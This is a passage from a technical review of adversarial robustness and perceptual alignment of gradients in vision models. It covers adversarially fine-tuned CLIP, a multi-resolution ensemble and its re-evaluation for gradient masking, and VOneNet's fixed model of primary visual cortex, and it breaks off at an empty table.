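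Wybitul and colleagues used an independent model as the judge because a pattern that exploits one model's quirks usually transfers poorly to others. This is a sensible check on whether the text and image representations correspond, but it is weaker evidence of perceptual alignment because some adversarial images do transfer. Fort and Whitaker cite a 2024 study that constructed such images against GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. Wybitul and colleagues say that people cannot reliably recognise their pictures. They add that a failed synthesis does not prove the representations are unrelated, because the optimisation may have failed or the prior may have been too restrictive.

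Other recent inversions of SigLIP and DINO models use decoders, networks trained to turn features back into images. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) trained decoders for several encoders, including SigLIP and SigLIP2, and compared the results. *Dino Forcing Flow Models* (2026) fed DINOv2 features into a flow model, an image generator related to diffusion models. One version reconstructed the original photographs with a structural similarity of 0.48 (1 is a perfect match). *FeatInv* (2025) used a pretrained diffusion model, with an added network trained on ImageNet, to search for a natural image whose features match the target.

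These methods can reveal what information an encoder retains, but they rely on a much stronger prior than DAS does. *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026) notes that the reconstructed image depends on the decoder's architecture and training data as well as on the features. A decoder that has learned what dogs look like can fill in fur and eyes that the features don't specify. Once trained, it can also produce the image without following the encoder's input gradient. An encoder could therefore allow excellent reconstructions even if its gradients look like noise.

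## Adversarially fine-tuned CLIP as the comparison

Several groups have fine-tuned CLIP on adversarial examples. The resulting models are a close comparison for ordinary CLIP because they share its architecture and original training. If the same optimiser generates images from both versions, any difference between the images must come from the fine-tuning.

### Two ways to fine-tune CLIP

Ganz and Elad (2023), in *CLIPAG*, replaced the class labels of adversarial training with captions. For each image x and its caption t, they searched for a small change that makes the two match less well, then updated the image network V to restore the match:

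$$\min_{\theta}\sum_{(x,t)}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le 1.5}\Big[1-\cos\big(V_\theta(x+\delta),\,T(t)\big)\Big]$$

The text network T stays fixed. In practice, the CLIPAG paper applies this to whole batches, with CLIP's contrastive loss. An L2 budget of 1.5, if spread evenly, changes each pixel value by about one brightness step. The budget was kept small because a larger one might damage what CLIP had learned, and because Aggarwal and colleagues had found that small budgets are enough to align gradients. The goal was aligned gradients rather than robustness, and the paper reports no accuracy under attack, so it's unclear how robust CLIPAG is.

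Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, used neither captions nor labels. Their method, FARE, trains a copy of CLIP's image network to give an altered image the embedding that the original network gave the unaltered one:

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_{x}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|V_\theta(x+\delta)-V_{\mathrm{orig}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

The fine-tuning took two passes through ImageNet, which required about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training. The fine-tuned network still works with CLIP's text network because its embeddings of clean images stay close to the original ones. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that if an embedding moves by some fraction of its original length, its cosine similarity to any text changes by at most twice that fraction.

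FARE also makes it easier to test what adversarial training adds, because the original CLIP is already the right control. Without the perturbation δ, FARE's loss would be zero from the start and training would change nothing. That control wouldn't be enough for CLIPAG, which also learns from new captions, or for TeCoA, an earlier method that adversarially trains CLIP to classify ImageNet pictures by their class names.

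### One optimiser, clean and robust encoders

In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several CLIP models with FARE and TeCoA at an L∞ budget of 4/255, then inverted the clean and robust versions in the same way. They started with a grey image with faint random noise and used 500 steps of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size, to move the image's embedding towards that of a photograph (feature inversion) or a text (text inversion).

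They used no augmentations, smoothness penalty or multi-resolution components. The only constraint was a maximum L2 distance of 100 from the starting image, which they call a regulariser. This constraint is weak. If the change is spread evenly, each pixel value can move by about 66 of the 255 brightness steps, and the constraint limits static and broad shapes equally.

Feature inversion of clean CLIP produced adversarial noise. Inverting the robust versions of the same ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, reproduced the photograph's subject, colours and layout, and sometimes small lettering. Different random starts gave pictures that differed mainly by small shifts or mirror flips. Text inversion of clean CLIP also produced mostly noise, while the robust versions produced pictures with recognisable features of the prompt, including famous paintings and people. These pictures were less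 realistic than the reconstructed photographs, perhaps because of the offset between CLIP's text and image embeddings.

Croce and colleagues also reconstructed 100 photographs from COCO and compared the results with the originals. They measured similarity with the inverted encoder itself, DINO (the predecessor of DINOv2), and a version of DINO fine-tuned with FARE.

| Encoder inverted | Similarity according to the same encoder | According to DINO | According to robust DINO |
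|---|---|---|---|
| Clean CLIP | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| CLIP with FARE | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.65 |

The 0.99 means that the optimisation succeeded on clean CLIP. It found an image that matches the photograph almost perfectly by CLIP's own measure, but that image is noise. The scores are only comparable within a column. The TeCoA model gave clean CLIP's noise a similarity of 0.64 to the original photographs, so a fairly high score doesn't guarantee visible resemblance. Croce and colleagues did not ask people to identify the pictures, but the difference between noise and a recognisable scene is easy to see.

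FARE tries to preserve the embeddings of photographs while changing how the network responds to small alterations of them. The large change in the gradient-based pictures fits the off-manifold account of Srinivas and colleagues, in which a network's response to unnatural changes determines whether its gradients look meaningful. However, nobody has measured off-manifold robustness in these models.

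Ganz and Elad's comparison of gradient maps also bears on the open question of whether averaging over noise can by itself align a network's gradients. Ordinary CLIP's gradient for a given text showed no visible relation to that text, only a blocky pattern from the square patches into which a Vision Transformer (ViT) divides an image. Averaging over noisy copies of the image, apparently without retraining the network on noise, reduced the blockiness and improved the alignment to some extent, but CLIPAG's gradients were clearly better. The maps were judged by eye and computed at unaltered images, so the comparison provides little evidence about synthesis.

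### How far augmentations can replace robustness

Croce and colleagues then repeated the text inversion with augmentations. At each step they made 32 copies of the image, changed their colours, shifted them, cut out parts, and averaged the resulting features. Clean CLIP now gave meaningful pictures too, but those from the robust models were clearly better, with much less fine-grained noise. Clean and robust models were inverted with the same augmentations, so the remaining difference comes from the fine-tuning.

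*CLIPAG* reports figures for a related comparison, in which the CLIPAG model replaced ordinary CLIP in CLIPDraw, a program that adjusts the curved strokes of a drawing to match a text. Ganz and Elad made drawings for 100 prompts, then had two other CLIP models pick each drawing's prompt from the full set. Random guessing would be right 1% of the time.

| Encoder guiding the drawing | Augmentations | Correct, ConvNeXt | Correct, large ViT |
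|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | no | 2% | 1% |
| CLIPAG | no | 19% | 32% |
| CLIP | yes | 31% | 70% |
| CLIPAG | yes | 52% | 72% |

Drawing with strokes is itself an image prior, since strokes cannot form pixel-level static, but ordinary CLIP did no better than chance with that prior alone. Augmentations helped it more than adversarial fine-tuning did. When both encoders had augmentations, CLIPAG led by 21 percentage points on one model's scores and by 2 on the other's. Adversarial fine-tuning evidently adds a great deal when there are no augmentations, but these scores differ so much that it is hard to say how much it adds to a good set of them.

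### Agreement with human judgements of similarity

The robust encoders also come closer to people's judgements of which images look alike. In a two-alternative forced-choice test, people see a reference image and choose the more similar of two others. An encoder's choice is the image whose embedding is closer to the reference's. Croce and colleagues used two collections of such judgements, NIGHTS and BAPPS. NIGHTS contains synthetic images that vary in features such as pose, colour, shape and number of items. BAPPS contains small patches of photographs with various distortions. The adversarial attack alters only the reference image.

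| Encoder | Fine-tuning | NIGHTS, clean | NIGHTS, L∞ 4/255 | NIGHTS, L2 3 | BAPPS, clean | BAPPS, L∞ 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | none | 87.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B | FARE | 90.6% | 74.3% | 66.1% | 74.0% | 19.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B | TeCoA | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.5% | 74.1% | 26.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | none | 85.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 68.3% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | FARE | 90.6% | 71.5% | 65.5% | 74.1% | 19.3% |
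| ViT-B/16 | TeCoA | 91.9% | 79.4% | 77.1% | 74.0% | 27.8% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy on clean images here, though it usually lowers it. The robustness looks genuine. On the FARE ConvNeXt, increasing the attack from 100 to 1,000 steps made almost no difference, and an attack that doesn't use gradients found no further adversarial examples. The TeCoA ConvNeXt's accuracy fell to zero at large enough budgets, as it should. These models belong with the adversarially trained networks of 2019, in the top-left cell of the table of possible outcomes.

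The ConvNeXt did slightly better than the ViTs on NIGHTS. It had the highest clean accuracy of any encoder before training on human judgements (92.3%) and the highest accuracy under L∞ attack. On BAPPS, it matched the ViTs on clean images but was slightly less robust.

Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses features that mean nothing to people and so gives more weight to those that do. Their other results support a change in weighting. After further training on the NIGHTS judgements, the clean ConvNeXt reached 95.4% and the FARE version 95.3%, so clean CLIP must already have contained the relevant information. The gain is limited to certain kinds of similarity. On THINGS, where the task is to pick the odd one out of three object images, clean CLIP scored 50.7%, the FARE model 51.2% and the TeCoA model 48.1%.

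People made these judgements about ordinary images, not about pictures generated by following gradients. Clean DINO agreed with people on 90.2% of the NIGHTS comparisons, nearly as often as CLIP with FARE, but its accuracy under the L∞ attack was only 1.1%, and inverting it produced noise. Good agreement with human similarity judgements therefore does not show that a model's gradients are perceptually aligned.

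### The cost in clean accuracy

Fine-tuning made CLIP noticeably worse at classifying unaltered images from the class names alone. Croce and colleagues give these figures for the ConvNeXt, including an average over 13 other datasets:

| Fine-tuning | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | Other datasets, clean | Other datasets, L∞ 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 0.0% | 71.6% | 0.0% |
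| FARE | 62.6% | 23.4% | 60.2% | 28.4% |
| TeCoA | 67.1% | 35.3% | 56.2% | 31.8% |

TeCoA trains on ImageNet's class names, which improves its results on ImageNet but worsens them on the other datasets. FARE loses less on those datasets, but its 11-point drop shows that it preserves the original embeddings only approximately.

CLIP loses less performance on clean images when it is fine-tuned with a smaller perturbation budget. Schlarmann and colleagues put their encoders into LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about images, and averaged its scores on four captioning and question-answering tasks. On clean images, the average was 76.2 with the original CLIP, 71.1 with FARE at 2/255 and 65.0 with FARE at 4/255. Under attack at 4/255, the averages were 1.0, 20.1 and 26.3.

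### Why robust gradients don't guarantee realism

*CLIPAG* also generates pictures from text without an image generator, but it relies on more than raw gradients. It starts from whichever of many blurry, random colour patterns best matches the prompt, and uses augmentations at each of 1,000 steps. The pictures had an FID of 42.3 on 30,000 COCO captions, which is far from photographic realism. Ganz and Elad note that the pictures are often cartoonish and sometimes match the prompt by spelling out words from it, such as "fiesta".

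Ganz and Elad were more critical of CLIPAG a year later. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) describes its pictures as often unrealistic and heavily dependent on augmentations, which suggests to them that the gradients alone are not informative enough. Their remedy, CLIP-JEM, keeps the adversarial loss and adds a second one. During training, they start from random noise and follow the network's own gradient towards a caption for 50 steps. The added loss then trains the network to give the resulting picture a low similarity to the caption and the real photograph a high one. As training goes on, following the gradient to an unrealistic picture therefore yields a lower similarity. CLIP-JEM's name comes from energy-based models, which assign low "energy" to probable data. Here the energy is the negative of the similarity.

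To isolate the effect of the added loss, they trained a large ConvNeXt with and without it, keeping the other settings the same:

| Training | Augmentations when generating | FID (lower is better) | CLIPSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPAG | no | 82.0 | 30.3 |
| CLIPAG | yes | 47.6 | 33.4 |
| CLIP-JEM | no | 26.7 | 31.7 |

Without augmentations, CLIPAG's FID is in the same range as the 72.5 and 92.7 that D'Orazio and colleagues obtained from ordinary CLIP with a strong prior. The comparison is rough because the architectures and numbers of images differ, but by this measure a strong prior can provide much of the benefit of adversarial fine-tuning.

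Ganz and Elad also trained the same model briefly with each loss alone and compared pictures for 16 prompts. The adversarial loss produced meaningful but unrealistic content, the energy loss produced nothing meaningful, and the combination worked best. This small visual test suggests that adversarial training makes the gradient's direction meaningful and the energy loss lowers the score of unnatural images.

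Off-manifold robustness seemed to lack that second property when a search starts from noise. Ordinary CLIP lacks it too. When Ganz and Elad blended random noise into pictures, ordinary CLIP's similarity scores rose at first, whereas CLIP-JEM's fell.

Architecture also made a large difference to realism. A ConvNeXt trained as CLIP-JEM reached an FID of 34.8, compared with 68.3 for a ViT of similar size, whose images showed a grid pattern from its patches. Ganz and Elad attribute the gap to a better built-in image prior in convolutional networks. If they are right, part of the apparent effect of training comes from that prior. But the two networks started from CLIP models trained on different data, so architecture may not explain the whole gap.

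## A multi-resolution ensemble with aligned gradients and disputed robustness

Adversarial fine-tuning gave CLIP both robustness and aligned gradients. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) claimed to get both without adversarial training, by changing a classifier's input and how it combines its predictions. They reported accuracy under attack close to that of the best adversarially trained networks, but this claim has held up less well than their finding that attacks on their model produce visible features of the target class.

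### From one image to twelve channels

The design is inspired by the human eye, which constantly makes tiny involuntary movements called microsaccades and sees sharply only near the centre of gaze. The brain therefore recognises an object from a stream of shifted and blurred views, whereas a standard network gets a single still image. Fort and Lakshminarayanan suspect that this variety makes human vision harder to fool. The analogy is loose, since their network receives all the views at once.

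For a CIFAR image of 32 by 32 pixels, the classifier works as follows:

1. It keeps the original and makes smaller copies of 16 by 16, 8 by 8 and 4 by 4 pixels.
2. It shifts each copy at random by up to three pixels, adds random noise, and slightly changes the contrast and the strength of the colours. The paper gives the noise strength as 0.1 in one place and 0.2 in another, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.
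3. It enlarges the copies to the same size and stacks them. Each has three colour channels, so the stack has twelve.
4. A ResNet-152 processes the stack. This network was pretrained on ImageNet, then given a new first layer that accepts twelve channels and fine-tuned on ordinary CIFAR images at a low learning rate.
5. At the intermediate layers, small linear classifiers turn the activations into class scores.
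6. A rule called CrossMax combines these scores into one answer.

The use of intermediate layers is based on an experiment with an ordinary ResNet-152. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked its final prediction at an L∞ budget of 8/255 and found that the classifiers at all but the last few layers still mostly recognised the original object. Attacks on early or middle layers also mostly affected layers near the one they targeted. Fooling the ensemble should therefore require a change that works at many depths at once. But these attacks targeted one layer at a time, so they don't show how hard such a change is to find.

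### The CrossMax rule

The usual way to combine predictors is to average their scores, which lets an attacker win by driving one predictor's score very high. CrossMax takes its idea from the Vickrey auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Let Z_nc be the score that predictor n gives to class c. The rule subtracts two maxima and then takes the k-th highest value for each class:

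$$\hat Z_{nc}=Z_{nc}-\max_{c'}Z_{nc'},\qquad \tilde Z_{nc}=\hat Z_{nc}-\max_{n'}\hat Z_{n'c},\qquad Y_c=k\text{-th highest of }\tilde Z_{1c},\dots,\tilde Z_{Nc}$$

The ensemble predicts the class with the highest Y_c. Fort and Lakshminarayanan use the median for separate networks of equal quality, and typically use the third-highest value for the layers of one network. In the following example, an attacker has caused one of three predictors to classify a dog as a car. Each cell lists the scores for dog, car and ship.

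| Predictor | Original scores | After the first subtraction | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5, 2, 1 | 0, −3, −4 | 0, −3, 0 |
| Second | 4, 3, −2 | 0, −1, −6 | 0, −1, −2 |
| Third (fooled) | 1, 12, 0 | −11, 0, −12 | −11, 0, −8 |
| Combined | mean: 3.3, 5.7, −0.3 | | median: 0, −1, −2 |

The mean picks "car" and CrossMax picks "dog". If the attacker raised the third predictor's score for "car" from 12 to 100, the mean for "car" would rise to 35, but the CrossMax result would stay the same.

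The second subtraction strongly affects the reported results, though it looks odd because it can only help classes that no predictor ranks first. With ten ordinary ResNet-18 networks and an L∞ budget of 4/255, accuracy under attack was 4% with neither subtraction, 4% with only the first, 0% with only the second and 22% with both. Reversing their order reduced accuracy to 0%.

The example also shows why the rule could hinder a gradient-based attack. Two predictors rank "dog" first, so its final score is exactly zero and stays there under any change too small to alter those rankings, which makes its gradient zero. For small changes, the score for "car" depends only on the second predictor. The gradient therefore doesn't show an attacker how to influence the other two predictors, even though the final answer depends on all three.

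### The reported robustness

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested their models at an L∞ budget of 8/255 with the version of AutoAttack intended for classifiers that use randomness.

| Classifier | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve-channel network alone | 89.17% | 41.44% | 65.70% | 25.00% |
| With CrossMax over its layers | 87.14% | 53.12% | 65.71% | 46.29% |
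| Three such ensembles combined | 90.20% | 71.88% | 67.71% | 48.16% |
| Best adversarially trained model then listed | – | 73.71% | – | 42.67% |

A smaller ResNet-18, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with the same design, reached 64.06% accuracy under attack, so ImageNet pretraining can't fully explain the result. Adding a little adversarial training raised the largest ensembles' accuracy under attack to 78.13% and 51.28%.

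The accuracies reported under attack appear to come from running the classifier again on the finished adversarial images. The paper also lists the accuracy remaining after each attack in the suite, which for the largest ensemble came to 68.75% on CIFAR-10 and 37.32% on CIFAR-100. The two measures probably differ because the classifier draws new noise each time it runs, so an image that fooled it once may not fool it again. On the second, stricter measure, the CIFAR-100 ensemble is less accurate than the best adversarially trained model. The CIFAR-10 results for the ResNet-152 also come from only 128 test images, so their standard error is about four percentage points.

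To test whether gradient masking had inflated their results, Fort and Lakshminarayanan replaced the k-th highest value with the mean in a lightly adversarially trained CIFAR-100 ensemble. Accuracy under attack fell from 57.81% to 39.06%, and they argued that masking would have caused a more drastic drop. The test is weak because both versions kept the random noise, which can also mask gradients, and both faced a standard attack that was not adapted to the defence.

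Earlier work gave reason to expect that a fitted attack would do better. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) had circumvented thirteen published defences, even though the original evaluations had included attempts at adaptive attacks. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) had found that ensembles built on transformed versions of the input were less robust than expected.

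### Pictures from the ensemble's network

The evidence for perceptual alignment comes from large targeted attacks on the twelve-channel ResNet-152 fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took 400 plain gradient steps towards a target class and let each pixel value change by up to 128/255. A pear became two apples when the attack added an edge down the middle. A white cloud became snow on a mountain, and an elephant turned green and spiky as it changed into a dinosaur.

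Starting from uniform grey also produced recognisable objects. They published four pictures for each of the 100 classes, so a lucky selection can't explain the result. The same procedure produced noise on a standard ResNet-152 and, on a leading adversarially trained network, what they describe as suggestive patterns rather than real images. Both of those networks also classified a generated apple as an apple, whereas the pictures made from each of them were classified as intended only by the network they came from. All of this rests on inspection by eye, as it did in 2019, but the contrast with the standard network is just as plain here.

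These pictures apparently come from the network without CrossMax. By the paper's figures, that network was the least robust of the three designs, with 25.00% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-100, or 13.28% by the stricter count. So the paper's results showed both good pictures and modest robustness before anyone re-examined the defence.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan nevertheless proposed that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically look meaningful to people. They called this the "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis".

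### The re-evaluation and Fort's reply

The first version of Zhang and colleagues' re-evaluation, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (November 2024), accepted that the gradients were perceptually aligned but reported that the right attack reduced the ensemble's accuracy to almost zero. However, the attack mistakenly started each of its several rounds from the previous round's output, so the changes added up. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that the total change to an image could reach 160/255, twenty times the stated limit. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error when Fort pointed it out.

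They then corrected the attack and repeated the evaluation on 100 test images. At the proper limit of 8/255, accuracy fell from about 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from about 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. With 100 images, the standard error is three or four points, far too small to explain the drops. Zhang and colleagues attribute the earlier results to gradient masking, caused by the defence's randomness and the way it combines predictions.

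In his reply, written before the corrected figures appeared, Fort also pointed out that Zhang and colleagues had attacked a quick public demonstration of the method. He ran his own adaptive attack, within the proper limit, on a stronger version that uses all 54 layers, and measured a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. Designers do not always find the worst case for their own defence, and even at face value, 20% is less than half of what the original paper claimed. No revised version of the defence appears to have followed.

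Fort also argues that if a change of 8/255 alters what people see, it is unfair to score the model's new answer as an error. In November 2024, he showed a lecture audience two attacked images with a short list of classes to choose from. The audience mostly called an attacked house a road and an attacked sea a mountain, just as the model did. This is a reasonable objection to the benchmark, particularly for pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, but two images can't show how often it applies. A proper test would have people label a random sample of the attacked images, along with the unaltered originals, and score the model against their answers.

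### What the aligned gradients failed to guarantee

If the corrected re-evaluation is right, the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis fails for this model, at least at the usual perturbation budget. The model's gradients can be used to generate convincing pictures of apples and mountains, but small perturbations make it misclassify most images. Anyone who took the pictures as a sign of robustness would have overestimated the model's robustness several times over.

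Gradients can be both meaningful and masked, because masking only requires that the gradient be a poor guide to the *closest* adversarial example. Following a gradient for 400 steps can turn an image into a picture of a mountain, yet miss a smaller, noise-like change in another direction that would also make the model classify the image as a mountain.

The case for alignment without any robustness is weaker. A standard network keeps almost no accuracy at 8/255, so 11% and 14% are still signs of some resistance. The CIFAR-10 figure lies between those that Aggarwal and colleagues found for networks trained at 1/255 and 2/255, which also had aligned gradients. Their network was different and their attack simpler, but the ensemble may therefore have the modest robustness that alignment needs. Measuring its accuracy at 1/255 or 2/255, under an attack fitted to it, would be more informative than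 measuring it again at 8/255.

### Noise and scale as a built-in prior

Fort and Whitaker later used noise, random shifts and multiple scales as an image prior for CLIP. In the ensemble, these operations are part of the classifier rather than added by the attacker, so the pictures are evidence about the model's gradients. The pictures' appearance might still come more from these operations than from anything the network has learned.

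The effect of the scales is easy to work out. Let D_r shrink the image to resolution r, let U_r enlarge it again, and let g_r be the gradient with respect to the enlarged copy. Leaving aside the shifts and colour changes, the gradient at the original pixels is

$$\nabla_x S=\sum_{r\in\{4,8,16,32\}}(U_rD_r)^{\top}g_r .$$

A pattern with two cycles across the picture survives in all four copies, while one with ten cycles survives only in the largest. If the network responded equally to every copy, broad patterns would receive up to four times as much gradient as fine ones. That is much less than the roughly hundredfold difference in Direct Ascent Synthesis, so the scales alone probably don't explain the pictures.

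Noise is a better candidate. The network was trained on noisy copies and draws fresh noise at every pass, so a 400-step attack on it resembles the one Kaur and colleagues ran on a smoothed classifier. The comparison also fits the re-evaluation. If an ordinary smoothed classifier used noise of 0.2 and gave the correct class 99% of its votes, its certified L2 radius would be about 0.47. On a CIFAR image, an L∞ change of 2/255 has an L2 norm of at most 0.43, but one of 8/255 can reach 1.74. Noise of this strength could therefore align a classifier's gradients and protect it against very small changes without making it robust at the usual budget. This is only an indication, because the ensemble has no such certificate.

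Fort and Lakshminarayanan also used these operations to attack seven ordinary ImageNet classifiers together, none of them trained for robustness. The optimisation included noise, random shifts and all resolutions from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224. After 50 steps the pictures resembled their target classes, and GPT-4 and Gemini Advanced described all eight examples correctly. This is close to the missing control for CLIP, and it suggests that a strong multi-resolution prior can produce recognisable pictures from standard classifiers as well. In a separate series on CLIP, noise alone produced only a hint of structure, and adding shifts brought out the shapes of buildings before any extra resolutions were added.

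None of these experiments uses the ensemble's own settings. To test whether the ensemble's training matters, one could fine-tune a standard ResNet-152 on CIFAR-100, average its class scores over the same four noisy, shifted copies, shown one at a time, and run the 400-step attack on this averaged classifier. The noise and scales would be the same, but the network would never have trained on them. If the attack still produced equally good images of apples, averaging would be enough to produce them.

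## VOneNet: a fixed model of the primary visual cortex as the first layer

VOneNet follows biology more closely than the multi-resolution ensemble, which borrowed an idea from the eye without modelling it. Its first stage is a fixed mathematical model of the primary visual cortex, based on recordings from monkeys, and the rest is an ordinary network trained on ordinary photographs. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) reported that this design resisted very small attacks about as well as an adversarially trained network. VOneNet could therefore be another case of perceptual alignment without adversarial training, although researchers have studied its accuracy much more than its gradients.

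The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of the cerebral cortex to process signals from the eyes. Each of its neurons responds to a small patch of the visual field, most strongly when the patch contains stripes or edges of a particular orientation and width. Neurons called simple cells respond strongly only if the light and dark parts also fall in the right places, while those called complex cells still respond if the stripes shift slightly.

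Dapello and colleagues got the idea for VOneNet from a correlation across 30 networks. The better a network's activations predicted the responses of 102 macaque V1 neurons to 450 images, the higher its accuracy under very weak adversarial attacks (r = 0.85). The three adversarially trained networks predicted V1 best, but the correlation was still 0.73 without them. Since adversarial training seemed to make networks more like V1, Dapello and colleagues tested whether building a model of V1 into a network would make it more robust.

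### How the VOneBlock works

To build a VOneNet, one removes the first block of an existing network, such as ResNet-50, and puts the VOneBlock in its place. The VOneBlock begins with a bank of Gabor filters. A Gabor filter is a patch of stripes that fades out towards its edges:

$$G(x,y)=\frac{1}{2\pi\sigma_x\sigma_y}\exp\Big[-\frac{x'^2}{2\sigma_x^2}-\frac{y'^2}{2\sigma_y^2}\Big]\cos\big(2\pi f x'+\phi\big)$$

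The coordinate x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ runs across the stripes, and y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ runs along them. The angle θ sets their orientation, the phase φ sets where the light and dark stripes fall, and the spatial frequency f is the number of stripe cycles per degree of the visual field. The widths σ_x = n_x/f and σ_y = n_y/f set how far the patch extends, and n_x and n_y are those widths in stripe cycles.

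Dapello and colleagues drew the filters' orientations, frequencies and sizes at random from distributions measured in monkeys. They assumed an image of 224 by 224 pixels spans 8 degrees, which makes 28 pixels per degree. They allowed frequencies up to 5.6 cycles per degree, or one cycle every five pixels. The VOneBlock applies each filter to a single colour channel at 56 by 56 positions in the image.

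It has 512 channels, half for simple cells and half for complex cells. A simple-cell channel keeps positive filter responses and sets negative ones to zero. A complex-cell channel combines the responses s and s̃ of two filters that differ only by a quarter of a cycle in phase:

$$C=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{s^2+\tilde s^2}$$

If the stripes in the image line up with the first filter, s and s̃ might be 1 and 0. After a shift of an eighth of a cycle, both would be about 0.71, and after a quarter of a cycle they would be 0 and 1. C is about 0.71 in all three cases.

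The last stage of the VOneBlock adds noise to imitate the variability of real neurons. When a monkey sees the same image repeatedly, the number of times a V1 neuron fires varies, with a variance roughly equal to its mean, as in a Poisson distribution. The VOneBlock scales its activations to match the average response of real neurons over 25 milliseconds, which is 0.324 spikes, then adds Gaussian noise with variance equal to each channel's activation. At that average, the noise has a standard deviation of √0.324, or 0.57, which is larger than the signal. The noise is on during both training and testing.

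A bottleneck then combines the 512 channels at each position into the number that the rest of the network takes as input, which is 64 for ResNet-50. Training adjusts the bottleneck and everything after it, while the filters stay fixed.

The VOneBlock explained 37.5% of the variance in the neurons' responses without any fitting to the recordings used in the comparison. That was more than any standard network explained and in the middle of the range for the adversarially trained networks.

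### Robustness compared with adversarial training

Dapello and colleagues attacked their networks with PGD under three norms, at two strengths each. The stronger attacks had budgets of 1/255 (L∞), 0.6 (L2) and 160 (L1), and the weaker ones had a quarter of these. The weaker L∞ attack, at 1/1020, changes each pixel value by at most a quarter of a brightness step, which is usually too small for an ordinary screen to display.

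They also used ImageNet-C, a set of test photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression. The table gives accuracies for four versions of ResNet-50, averaged within each category of corruption. The third version was trained with noise designed to make it misclassify images and on photographs with altered textures.

| ResNet-50 version | Clean | Six attacks, average | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
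|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.6% | 16.4% | 27% | 34% | 44% | 46% |
| Adversarial training, L∞ 4/255 | 62.4% | 52.3% | 20% | 32% | 31% | 43% |
| Noise and altered textures | 74.1% | 17.3% | 61% | 41% | 56% | 55% |
| VOneResNet50 | 71.7% | 51.1% | 33% | 36% | 39% | 50% |

VOneResNet50's accuracy under attack came within about a percentage point of the adversarially trained network's, and it kept far more of its accuracy on clean images. The VOneBlock also made AlexNet and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, substantially more robust. The benefit for corrupted images was small and uneven. Accuracy rose from 47.0% to 63.3% on pixelated images but fell from 43.6% to 30.1% on images with fog, and the average gain over all 15 corruptions was about one point.

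The average over six attacks makes VOneResNet50 look closer to an adversarially trained network than it is. The adversarially trained network loses little accuracy under such small perturbations, so its score depends mainly on its clean accuracy, which is low. It kept 84% of its clean accuracy under attack, while VOneResNet50 kept 71%.

At larger perturbation budgets, VOneResNet50 is much less robust than an adversarially trained ResNet-50. It withstands perturbations about four times as large as a standard ResNet-50 does, but its accuracy falls close to chance at an L∞ budget of 4/255 or an L2 budget of 2.4. Engstrom and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 still classified more than a third of images correctly at an L2 budget of 3. VOneNet's robustness is therefore modest, but Aggarwal and colleagues showed that modestly robust networks can still have aligned gradients.

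### How the attacks dealt with the noise

Random noise at test time can cause gradient masking, so Dapello and colleagues designed their attack to work around it. They wrote the noisy activation as

$$\tilde a = a+\sqrt{a}\,\xi,\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,1),$$

which separates the random draw ξ from the activation a. The attack can then differentiate through the noise as through any other step. At each of 64 PGD steps, it averaged the gradient over ten draws. At an L∞ budget of 1/255 this lowered accuracy from 36.4% to 30.3%, so a standard attack would have overestimated the network's robustness.

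Optimising the attack further had little effect. With a better step size and 128 draws per step, accuracy on a sample of 500 images fell from 29.15% to 26.0%. Running the attack for 1,000 steps lowered accuracy by another half a point, and restarting it from random points didn't strengthen it. Accuracy fell steadily to zero as the perturbation budget grew. With the noise switched off, a different gradient-based attack gave nearly the same result as PGD.

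These checks are more thorough than those for many defences that later failed. They don't include a gradient-free attack. However, a standard ResNet-50 has 0.8% accuracy at the same budget, and a missed attack seems unlikely to remove the whole difference.

### What the filters and the noise contribute

Dapello and colleagues trained six variants, each with one part of the VOneBlock removed or changed, to find out which parts matter. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the full VOneResNet50.

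| Change to the VOneBlock | Attacks | Corruptions | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter settings drawn uniformly | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| No filters above 2 cycles per degree | −3.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
| No filters below 2 cycles per degree | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| No complex cells | −4.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| No simple cells | −2.0 | −4.8 | −2.1 |
| No noise | −30.6 | +1.5 | +2.6 |

Removing the noise cost almost seven times as much accuracy under attack as any other change. The results by norm are even clearer:

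| Attack budget | VOneResNet50 | Without noise |
|---|---|---|
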